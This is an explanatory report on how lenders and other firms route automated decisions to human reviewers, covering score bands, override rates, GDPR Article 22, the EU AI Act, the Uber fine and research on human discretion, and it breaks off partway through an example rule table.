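# Exception routing in automated decision systems: review rules, reviewer logs and model governance

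## What is an exception in an automated decision system?

An automated decision system is software that turns data about a case into an action, such as granting a loan, stopping a card payment, paying an insurance claim or freezing an account. An exception is a case that the system does not decide alone but sends to a person. In consumer lending, the software usually decides the clear cases and staff decide the rest. Written rules determine which cases become exceptions. Reviewers record what they decided and why, and other people can later check that record against what happened. Much of the vocabulary comes from credit scoring, the statistical ranking of borrowers by risk, so a lender is a convenient example.

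### One application from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a lender receives 10,000 applications for personal loans a month. A statistical model estimates each applicant's probability of default, defined here as falling 90 days behind on payments within two years. The lender declines applicants above a cut-off of 8% unless a reviewer decides otherwise. Three reviewers each handle 20 cases in an eight-hour day, which gives them 24 minutes per case. Over 20 working days a month, they review 1,200 cases, or 12% of the applications.

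One applicant, a self-employed tiler, asks to borrow $6,000 over three years. The inputs are her entries on the form (income of $4,000 a month, existing repayments of $900) and her credit bureau file, which shows two late payments last spring. The model uses these to compute her score, a 7.4% probability of default.

The software then checks the lender's policy rules, which are conditions that management sets separately from the score. One rule bars anyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years. Another caps total monthly repayments at 40% of income, and the new loan would bring hers to about $1,100, or 27.5%. She passes both. Real lenders also apply rules in addition to scores. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US agency that insures deposits and examines banks, mentions bankruptcy as one criterion outside the score in its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit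 Card Activities* (2024), whose chapter on underwriting dates from March 2007.

The exception rules apply last. An exception rule is a written, versioned condition that sends every case meeting it to review. Version 3 of this lender's main rule covers predicted probabilities from 6% to 10%, so it includes the tiler's 7.4%. Routing is the step that sends a case either to automatic action or to a particular reviewer, and her case goes to a reviewer's queue. The reviewer reads her bank statements and a hospital letter, sees that the late payments happened during the weeks of her treatment, and approves the loan. The disposition is his recorded decision, with its reason.

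The outcome is known two years later, when the tiler has made every payment. It is separate from the disposition, though people easily confuse the two, especially when a database has a single column headed "result". A default would not by itself have shown that the reviewer judged badly, and if he had declined her, the lender would never have learned whether she would have paid.

### Approve, review or block

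Under the lender's main exception rule, the system approves applications that score below 6%, sends those from 6% to 10% to a person, and declines those above 10%. A payment system would block the transaction instead of declining an application. Within the 6% to 10% band, the 8% cut-off still determines which decision the score supports when there is no other information. The 6% and 10% thresholds are illustrative, since the right values depend on what each kind of mistake costs and how many cases 1,200 reviews can cover.

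The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling*, another chapter of the 2007 manual, describes this scheme as "cut-off bands", ranges of scores in which the applicant gets additional judgmental review. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, uses the term "gray zone" strategies in *Credit Card Lending*. In these strategies, automated underwriting approves high scores and rejects low ones, and underwriters review the borderline applications. According to the OCC, most large retail credit operations work this way, while small banks with low volumes tend to treat the score as one of many inputs to a human decision.

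Computer scientists study the same arrangement as machine learning with a reject option. "Reject" here means withholding a prediction, not turning down an applicant. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) write such a model as a pair of functions, a predictor *h* and a rejector *r*. For a case *x*, the combined model returns *h(x)* when *r* is positive and a rejection symbol otherwise. A common method, used in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), measures confidence by the largest class probability and withholds the prediction when that probability is below a threshold *t*. Raising *t* sends more cases to people but reduces errors among the cases the system keeps.

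The largest-class-probability measure works badly for lending. An applicant whose default probability is exactly at the 8% cut-off has a 92% probability of repaying, so the prediction counts as confident by that measure. Yet the lender's decision is least certain at this score, because the slightest change in the estimate would reverse it. With *t* set at 90%, the rule would send to review everyone between 10% and 90%, all of whom the lender would otherwise decline, and almost nobody between 6% and 10%. A system that decides by a cut-off therefore has to measure confidence as the score's distance from that cut-off.

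### Where the word "override" comes from

An override is a human decision that departs from the model's output or from a policy rule. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) already listed "excessive overrides" among the problems that examiners had seen at banks, and dated the first scoring models to more than 50 years earlier. By 2007 the FDIC distinguished between low-side overrides, which approve applicants whom the score would decline, and high-side overrides, which decline applicants whom the score would accept. "Low" and "high" refer to scores on which a higher number means a safer borrower. On the invented lender's scale, a higher number means a riskier borrower, so its low-side overrides approve applicants *above* 8%.

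The FDIC also defines a separate rate for each kind, with its own denominator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 7,600 of the month's 10,000 applicants score at or below 8% and reviewers decline 152 of them. The high-side override rate is 152 out of 7,600, or 2%. If reviewers approve 120 of the other 2,400, the low-side rate is 5%. The overall rate is 272 out of 10,000, or 2.7%, and it could stay the same even if many overrides shifted from one kind to the other.

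Overrides differ in their reasons as well as their directions. The FDIC describes three types. Informational overrides occur when management learns something that the score did not include, policy overrides follow special rules for certain types of application, and intuitional overrides rest on judgment. A hospital letter explaining late payments would support an informational override. The term "override" has since spread beyond credit cards, and the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, applies it to human intervention in automated decisions generally.

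The word "override" arguably does not fit cases in the review band. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of essays on mortgage lending, the economist Stanley Longhofer described underwriting as sorting applications into Yes, No and Maybe. He argued that because the scoring model makes no decision about a Maybe, the person who decides it is not overriding anything. He accepted the term for credit cards, where lenders seldom depart from a fixed cut-off.

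Whether he is right about a lender depends on whether it attaches a recommendation to the cases in its band. The invented lender does. The tiler's approval at 7.4% agrees with the 8% cut-off, so it is not an override, whereas approval at 9% would be a low-side override. If a lender drops the cut-off inside its band, it has no overrides to count there, so its override rate will fall even if its reviewers make the same decisions as before.

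"Exception" also has a narrower meaning in banking. The FDIC defines policy and underwriting exceptions as conditions in *approved* loans that violate the bank's own policies or guidelines. The tiler's loan breaks no policy, so it would not be an exception under that definition. It became one in the wider sense used here when it entered the reviewer's queue.

On 17 April 2026 the three US federal banking agencies replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from decisions that rest on faulty or misused models. The OCC announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the 1997 bulletin among the rescinded documents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial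 theories to produce estimates. This definition excludes deterministic rules with no such theory behind them.

Under that definition, the lender's score comes from a model, but its 40% repayment cap does not. An exception rule is harder to classify because someone may have chosen its thresholds by statistical analysis. For tools outside the guidance, the Federal Reserve leaves controls to each bank's risk management, so a bank could validate its score carefully and still let anyone edit the rule that determines which cases a person sees.

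### Four things that people confuse

In everyday talk, "the model got that one wrong" can describe any of four situations.

| Situation | What it consists of | When the lender can know |
|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence prediction | The score lies close to the cut-off | As soon as the model has run |
| Breach of policy | The application fails a written condition | As soon as the software has checked the rules |
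| Override | A person departs from the score or from a rule | When the reviewer records the disposition |
| Model error | The estimate is wrong for applicants of this kind | Usually after outcomes from many loans |

An application can break a policy rule even when the model's prediction is confident. For example, an applicant might have a predicted default probability of 2% but repayments that would reach 46% of income, which breaches the cap. If the lender sends the case to review, either decision is an override, because declining the application departs from the score, which the FDIC would call a high-side override on policy grounds, and approving it departs from the rule. A log entry that reads only "override: yes" is nearly useless here because it doesn't show which of the two the reviewer overrode.

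Model error is the hardest of the four to establish. If a model gives each of 1,000 applicants a 3% chance of default, about 30 will default even if the model is perfect, so a single default doesn't show that the model is wrong. A more useful test is to compare predicted and actual default rates across a group. The Federal Reserve uses the term "outcomes analysis" for comparing a model's outputs with real-world results. Calibration is the adjustment that brings the predicted and actual rates into line. In an FDIC example of a bank that needs calibration, an industry chart predicts that 1 in 20 consumers with a certain score will become bad accounts, but the bank finds that 5 in 20 do.

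An override is weak evidence of model error. The reviewer may have seen a document that the model didn't have, in which case the model's estimate was reasonable given its inputs. The reviewer may also be mistaken.

### Why a score band is not enough

If the invented lender received applications from the FDIC's miscalibrated group, the system would approve them all, because their predicted default rate of 5% is below the lower threshold. Their true rate is 25%, but the review band would not send any of them to a reviewer, because it relies on the same incorrect prediction.

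A bad input can do the same to a single case. Suppose the lender's model is a logistic regression, a scoring method in which each input adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of default (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment). Every extra $1,000 of monthly income lowers the log-odds by 0.05. On correct data, an applicant who earns $4,000 a month would have a 9% probability of default, or log-odds of about −2.31, and go to review. But he types his annual income, $48,000, into the monthly field. The extra $44,000 lowers the log-odds by 2.2 to −4.51, which reduces the probability to 1.1%. In a model of this form, even an implausibly large income makes an applicant appear safer. The system approves him at once, and the same error makes it almost impossible for him to breach the 40% repayment cap.

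Hendrickx and colleagues explain why a single check cannot catch every exception by distinguishing ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. A case is ambiguous when similar cases have different outcomes, perhaps because a relevant input is missing, or when the chosen type of model cannot express the true relationship. More training data may not fix either problem. A case is novel when it is too unlike the training examples, because the data never covered such cases, a sensor broke, the population drifted, or somebody built the case to mislead the model. Many models perform poorly when they have to extrapolate.

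The two need different mechanisms. A score band is what Hendrickx and colleagues call a dependent rejector. It works from the predictor's output, so it is only as good as the confidence measure derived from that output. To catch novel cases, a designer can instead put a separate filter in front of the predictor that compares each case with the training data and ignores the score. This filter would probably stop the application with the $48,000 monthly income, but it would pass an ordinary applicant scored at 8%, so a lender may want both.

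Longhofer drew a similar distinction in lending. He separated "marginal" applications, where ordinary strengths and weaknesses nearly balance, from "irregular" ones, which have features too rare for a model to assess or lack information it needs. He thought scoring models were good at weighing ordinary factors against each other and that people were needed for the irregular cases. A score band, however, sends reviewers mostly marginal applications. Near the cut-off, the lender has little to gain on average from either decision, so a review is useful mainly when the reviewer can find out something the model lacked, as the tiler's reviewer did. If the reviewer only weighs the same inputs again, the 24 minutes might have been better spent on an applicant at 1.1% with an impossible income.

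Three further triggers can send such applicants to a person. The first is that the case is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the data on which the model was trained or tested, whatever its score. The second is a single dominant input. Attribution methods divide a model's output among its inputs, and the share assigned to one input is its feature contribution. For the applicant with the mistyped income, that one field accounts for the whole difference between review and instant approval. The third is stacked overrides, which are several overrides that bear on the same case or decision path. For example, one employee may have waived the proof of income for an application and another may have allowed repayments above the cap. Each decision may be defensible, and the score may be a comfortable 4%, but nobody has yet considered the two overrides together.

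## When does the law require a person to review a decision?

The invented lender chose its own review band, but the law requires human involvement in some decisions. Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom gives people a right to human involvement when software makes a serious decision about them. The EU's AI Act requires firms to assign competent people to oversee certain systems, and a California bill applies a similar idea to dismissals. The timing of human involvement matters most for routing. Some provisions require a person to make the decision before it affects the customer, while others allow review to wait until the customer complains.

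American borrowers have no general federal right to have a person review a decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give its reasons for declining an application, but the lender can comply without anyone having looked at the case. The example therefore assumes that the invented lender also has customers in the EU.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The regulation's preamble gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application, as the invented lender does for everyone it scores above 10%.

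The article's requirements don't depend on the technology. An automatic decline for breaching the lender's repayment cap is automated processing just as much as a decline based on the score. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) says the distinction depends on the consequence for the person.

Under guidelines finalised in 2018 by the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, a decision is still "solely" automated if an employee just clicks "confirm" on whatever the software proposes. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in April 2023, in an earlier case that drivers brought against Uber. According to Eurofound's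 *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, the court rejected the company's claim to have a "human in the loop" because it found that the reviews were only symbolic.

Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
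- the person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Under the exception for decisions authorised by law, the authorising law must provide the safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

A lender would probably rely on the contract exception, but it would have to show that the automated decision is "necessary". Under the 2018 guidelines, a firm must consider whether a less intrusive method would work, although an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to make a shortlist. The invented lender could make a similar argument because it has 10,000 applications and three reviewers. A regulator could reply that the lender chose to employ only three.

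The answer greatly affects staffing. Suppose 1,800 of the lender's monthly applicants score above 10%. If no exception applies, a person has to consider all of them before the lender declines them. At 24 minutes each, that takes 720 hours, but the three reviewers have only 480 between them. If the contract exception applies and 5% of the 1,800 contest the decision, reviewers have 90 extra cases, or 36 hours of work. Review on request takes little reviewer time partly because few people ask for it, and some don't know they can. In a survey the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention, PPC Land reports.

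Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, a consumer applying for a loan can ask for human intervention, including a review of the decision, if the creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing. This removes part of the argument about "solely", because an applicant could ask for a review even if a human reviewer had declined the loan after seeing an automated score.

### When someone else computes the score

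Lenders often buy scores from a credit bureau, and it was long unclear whether the lender or the bureau made the "decision". The EU Court of Justice ruled on this question on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

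The Court disagreed, holding that computing the probability is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant would have to seek an explanation from the lender, which did not know how the score worked, and the bureau, which did know, would not have to give one. The Court also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, so a firm breaches it even if nobody has invoked the right.

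National bodies have since applied the article to credit data. PPC Land mentions a September 2025 Austrian ruling against automated credit scoring indicators and an August 2026 Berlin court decision upholding an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before site visits.

The Court gave no figure for "strongly". Cash.Online's *Der teuerste Satz des Jahres lautet* (2026), a column by a German data protection consultant, suggests counting how often a person corrects the software's proposal, and treats a rate near zero as a warning. This rule of thumb has no legal standing, but it is easy to apply. The invented lender's reviewers made 272 overrides in 1,200 reviews, or 23%, so their work would be hard to call symbolic, although the rate doesn't show whether they decided well.

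### The Uber decision

The clearest recent case of a missing exception rule is Uber's. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced a fine of €824,990,000 against the company. The facts come mainly from two regulators' summaries, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (8 October) and *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority that received the original complaint.

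Uber's software tracked drivers' behavior and customer ratings. It temporarily suspended a driver's account when it detected possible fraud or when ratings were low, and permanently suspended it when ratings stayed low. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reported for Reuters that a driver could be flagged for fraud for, among other things, taking a detour that the system classified as unnecessary or accepting a trip that, according to the system, the driver did not intend to complete. An innocent driver might have an explanation for either, such as a closed road, but the software had no way to receive it.

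The AP found that Uber had breached Article 22 because, according to the CNIL, no human intervened in these decisions and a driver with a blocked account could earn nothing through the platform. It also found a breach of Article 13, because Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decision-making. The European Data Protection Board dates the incidents to 2018–2022, though some press reports date them to 2020–2022. The case began with 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%.

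Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. The AP maintains that software sometimes permanently removed low-rated drivers. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, saying that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, for which The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* found no published total. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber said it ended the fraud suspension process in 2021 and ratings-based deactivation in 2022.

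Uber has appealed. The European Data Protection Board's notice of 8 October states that no court had yet made a final decision, and Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary of 4 November, mentions the appeal but no ruling. The dispute over permanent deactivation may therefore be decided for or against Uber. The finding on temporary suspensions seems more likely to survive the appeal, because Uber reportedly defends them mainly by saying they were short.

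That finding has the wider consequences, since many firms freeze first and investigate later. *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) quotes the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that "these decisions should have been looked at first by a human being". Urgency is not one of the exceptions. A fraud team could reasonably object that money may be gone before anyone has read the file, and the GDPR's preamble names fraud prevention among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions, but the firm still needs such a law or another exception. It can often choose a milder automatic step, such as holding one payment for an hour while a reviewer looks at it, which will rarely affect anyone as seriously as shutting off their income.

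In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land notes that under the proposed text a firm could let software alone make a decision even where a human could have made it. That would weaken the regulator's position in the dispute over the word "necessary". The change was still a proposal in August 2026.

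### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR regulates a decision about a person, whereas the AI Act regulates the system that helps to produce it. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops it or markets it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

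- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also keep the system's logs. A lender that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

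Article 14 requires that someone *can* override the output, but nothing described above requires a person to review every case, or any particular case. On a plain reading, a lender could satisfy Article 14 with trained staff who monitor the system and intervene when something looks wrong, as long as that is enough for the risks involved. The same lender could still breach Article 22 of the GDPR by declining applicants automatically without a valid exception. The one firm requirement about individual cases concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Subject to some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

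Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. These include assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so the list covers the lender's loan decisions but probably not its blocks on suspicious payments. They also include pricing life and health insurance and deciding the terms or the end of a working relationship, so a system like Uber's may well be covered. It is debatable whether the lender's logistic regression is an "AI system" at all, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude some simple statistical methods. The Act's preamble also excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and that exclusion would apply to most exception rules.

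The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

### The United Kingdom and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D. These define when a decision is based solely on automated processing, which the EU text leaves to guidelines and courts. A decision meets the UK definition if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

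The larger change is that the UK now generally permits significant automated decisions, while the EU prohibits them unless an exception applies. The UK keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data. Mills & Reeve point out that a British firm can rely on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that the EU does not accept for such decisions. In return, the firm has to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The invented lender could thus use software alone to decline British applicants above 10%, without proving necessity, as long as a reviewer was available to those who objected. Mills & Reeve add that the change would not necessarily have made Uber's process lawful in Britain.

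California's SB 947 deals with employment and has a starting date of 1 July 2027. It pursues the same aim as the earlier SB 7, which the governor vetoed in October 2025. SB 7 would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker. An employer that relied *primarily* on such a system would have needed a human reviewer to examine the system's output and gather other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations or the worker's own work. That duty to gather other information is more specific than anything in the European texts, and it would have ruled out a review in which someone only reread the score. An employer should confirm SB 947's status and final wording before writing a rule from it.

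### Turning the provisions into exception rules

A phrase such as "no account closure without review" is only a policy until the software can enforce it. A usable version might read: "The system may not close an account, or suspend it for suspected fraud, until a reviewer with power to refuse has recorded a disposition." Unlike the short phrase, this wording specifies that the rule covers temporary suspensions, that review must come before the closure or suspension, and that the reviewer must be able to refuse. It also means that an account stays open if the review queue is full, because no disposition has been recorded.

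| Provision | When a person must act | Possible exception rule |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, no exception available | Before the decision takes effect | No account closure without a reviewer's disposition |
| GDPR Article 22, contract or consent | When the customer asks | Every contested decline goes to a reviewer who can reverse it |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D, ordinary data | When the customer asks | The same rule, with a notice that tells the customer how to ask |
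| AI Act Article 14, remote biometric identification | Before anyone acts on a match | No action until two people have separately confirmed the match |
| SB 7, as vetoed | Before discipline or dismissal | No dismissal until a reviewer has gathered evidence besides the output |

All of these rules depend on how a decision would affect someone or whether that person objects, not on the state of the model. The GDPR, the AI Act and the UK provisions set no confidence threshold below which a person must review a case, nor do they list an out-of-distribution input, a dominant feature contribution or stacked overrides as a reason for review. Article 14 comes closest by requiring that overseers be able to notice anomalies, but the firm decides what counts as an anomaly and which cases to stop. The SCHUFA test of drawing "strongly" on a score resembles a limit on a single dominant input, though it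 concerns a company's reliance on the score rather than how the score was built. A lender could therefore obey every provision in the table and still approve the man who typed his annual income into the monthly field, since he has no reason to contest a loan he wanted.

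## Should a written rule or the reviewer decide what gets reviewed?

Except where the law requires a person to decide, a lender can choose which applications its reviewers examine. It can set a written rule, or let reviewers browse the month's applications and pick out any that seem odd. People who argue about this choice often cite evidence on whether staff should be able to overrule a score, which is a different question.

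### Two kinds of discretion

Selection discretion is the freedom to choose which cases get reviewed, and decision discretion is the freedom to choose what happens to a case under review. The tiler's reviewer had only decision discretion. He could approve or decline her application, but the score band determined that it went into his queue. A fraud analyst might have only selection discretion, if she may open any account she likes but must freeze every one that has failed three identity checks.

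The argument for written rules is mainly an argument against letting people choose which cases get reviewed. One concern is that this discretion can lead to unequal treatment. If two applicants both score 10.5% and only one gets a second look, because the branch manager knows her brother, the other is at a disadvantage even if every reviewer is scrupulous. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's collection, the researcher Dan Immergluck cites the Deposit Guaranty case, in which a lender favored non-minority applicants in its overrides. The collection's editors warn that second reviews can produce unlawful disparities if the lender has no settled guidelines for them. A rule can also treat groups unequally, for instance by sending everyone with a short credit history to a slow queue, but critics can read the rule and count the people it affects.

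Rules are also reproducible, unlike a reviewer's hunches. If the lender reruns version 3 of its score-band rule on March's applications, it gets the same list every time. It can test a draft version with an upper limit of 9% and count the cases it would send to review before using it on live applications.

Finally, a written rule lets the lender know which group of applications its review results describe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers browse 3,000 applications scoring below 2%, open 50 that look strange, and find 10 with a false income. The lender can infer almost nothing about the other 2,950 from that 20% error rate, because nobody can say what "strange" meant. If a rule instead selects every application with a stated monthly income above $25,000, and reviewers find 10 errors in 50, the lender knows the error rate for that group. It would still need a random sample of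 the remaining applications to estimate their error rate.

None of this shows that reviewers should have little decision discretion. That depends on how well people do when they depart from a score.

### What happens when people overrule a score

In hiring, managers seem to do badly at deciding when to make exceptions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2015, revised 2017, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018). The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone. The test lengthened the average stay in the job by just over 25%, a large gain in a business where the median recruit left after 99 days.

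Hoffman and colleagues count an "exception" each time a manager hires a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one goes unhired. They divide the number of exceptions by the largest number the manager could have made. For example, a manager with five green (higher-rated) and five yellow applicants hires two greens and one yellow. The manager chose the yellow applicant over three unhired greens, which makes three exceptions. Hiring three yellows and no greens would have made 15, so the exception rate is 3 out of 15, or 20%. The average rate in their data was 22%.

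Managers with exception rates one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even when compared with colleagues at the same location who had similar applicants. A more direct comparison covers managers who hired a red applicant over greens and yellows, then hired some of those greens and yellows in a later month. The greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only 4% longer than the yellows, and that difference was statistically uncertain.

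The data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned him down looks as if he had ignored the test. The firms also didn't assign discretion at random. Hoffman and colleagues tried to allow for both problems, and also found no sign that the exceptions brought in more productive workers. They caution that limiting discretion could demoralise managers and waste good managers' knowledge.

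Bail decisions are harder to assess, because a judge who detains more people will see less misconduct regardless of skill. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) therefore compares each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended release or detention, and judges departed from it in 18% of cases. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again, which only released defendants can do, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate what detained defendants would have done. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, which allowed them to base the estimate on similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

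At the same release rate, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than choosing overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues published the work in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with these shares unchanged.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, in the same parts of the risk range and for defendants with similar records. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on release had been arrested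 for a serious violent offense. A lender that capped everyone's overrides at the same number would therefore restrict its best reviewer as much as its worst. It would first have to identify its better reviewers, which it could not do from override rates alone.

Screeners at a child-welfare hotline did better when the score itself was faulty. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined 11,802 calls to Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from before and after the county introduced a risk score from 1 to 20. Cases that scored high enough for risk of removal from the home were labeled "mandatory", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. For a time, a software fault fed the model wrong inputs, so some cases were wrongly labeled mandatory and others wrongly went without the label.

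Screeners sent 66% of all labelled cases for investigation, but only 57% of those with a mistaken label. They were better at noticing danger that the score had missed. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they sent on almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these decisions. Of the cases sent on, the county opened or continued services for more than half of those whose score was too low and 15% of the rest.

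The result needs careful interpretation because "mistaken" here means different from what the model would have calculated with correct inputs, and many of the differences were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still open the underlying records, which were correct, and that they had learned the job before the score existed. It also mattered that a person handled every call, so a screener saw the case even when the label failed to appear. At the invented lender, nobody looks at the 88% of applications that no rule selects, so even good reviewers cannot catch the cases a rule misses.

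### When discretion helps

In all three studies, people decided whatever cases came to them. The closest thing to a test of letting reviewers choose their cases comes from trade credit, in which suppliers let business customers pay later. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment with 428 suppliers that used a platform called Credit2B. The platform's neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, a random half of the suppliers got an on-screen slider to raise or lower that limit. The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, far too many to study individually, so suppliers had to choose whose limits to reconsider.

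Suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations, and their customers' payment defaults fell by 13% more than the control group's. The gain came almost entirely from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms with accounts. Payment got worse where several suppliers competed for a customer. Suppliers with the slider also won more orders, so some may have knowingly accepted the extra risk.

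The experiment followed payments for only two months. The platform did not save the slider's movements, so Costello and colleagues inferred them from the amounts lent. Costello also sat on the advisory board of the company that ran the platform. The abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), describes the effects as more pronounced in competitive markets but doesn't mention worse payment there, so that finding may have changed. Even so, a randomised trial with real money is better evidence of cause than a comparison of managers who chose their own exception rates.

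The hiring and credit results are compatible if the value of human judgment depends on whether the person knows something the model doesn't. A supplier talks to its customers and sees their orders, whereas the recruiters did not usually work with the people they hired. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern at a Chinese small-business lender. Its loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions involved more soft information, meaning facts that are hard to enter as numbers. They added less when their own interests diverged from the lender's. Slides for the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, show that the lender let software decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought loan officers back.

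Difficulty alone is a poor reason to send a case to a person. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriting and had 6.8% lower default rates. People did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. Many exception rules select those risky and complex loans for review. As with cases near the cut-off, review helps mainly when the reviewer finds information the model lacked.

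The lender could turn Costello's result into a written rule, such as "review any business with no published accounts and no online presence". Reviewers may be good at noticing where they can help, and a rule would apply what they noticed to everyone. Alternatively, the lender could train a model to choose which cases to review, an approach called learned deferral.

### How staff respond to control

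Restrictions on staff can also distort the data that a rule uses. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, studied small-business lending in which a loan officer proposes a client's credit rating and a credit officer approves it. This control led loan officers to propose inflated ratings. Credit officers expected the inflation and reversed part of it. The more experienced loan officers inflated the parts of the rating that credit officers were least likely to correct.

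The same could happen at the invented lender if sales staff can edit applications and dislike waiting for a review. With the same income weight as before (0.05 in log-odds per $1,000 a month), adding only about $400 to the monthly income field would move an applicant from 6.1% to just below 6%. The system would then approve the loan without review, and the log would show no breach of the rule. To catch this, the lender can keep every earlier value of each field and look for edits that move applications across a threshold.

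Brown and colleagues' finding suggests that the people who gain from approvals should not control the inputs to an exception rule. It doesn't support leaving the selection of files to discretion, since a loan officer who can choose which files to send for review has no need to falsify anything.

### One complete exception rule

This report has so far described the lender's main rule only as a range of scores. The full text of version 3, with invented details, might read as follows.

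| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Score band, version 3, replacing version 2 |
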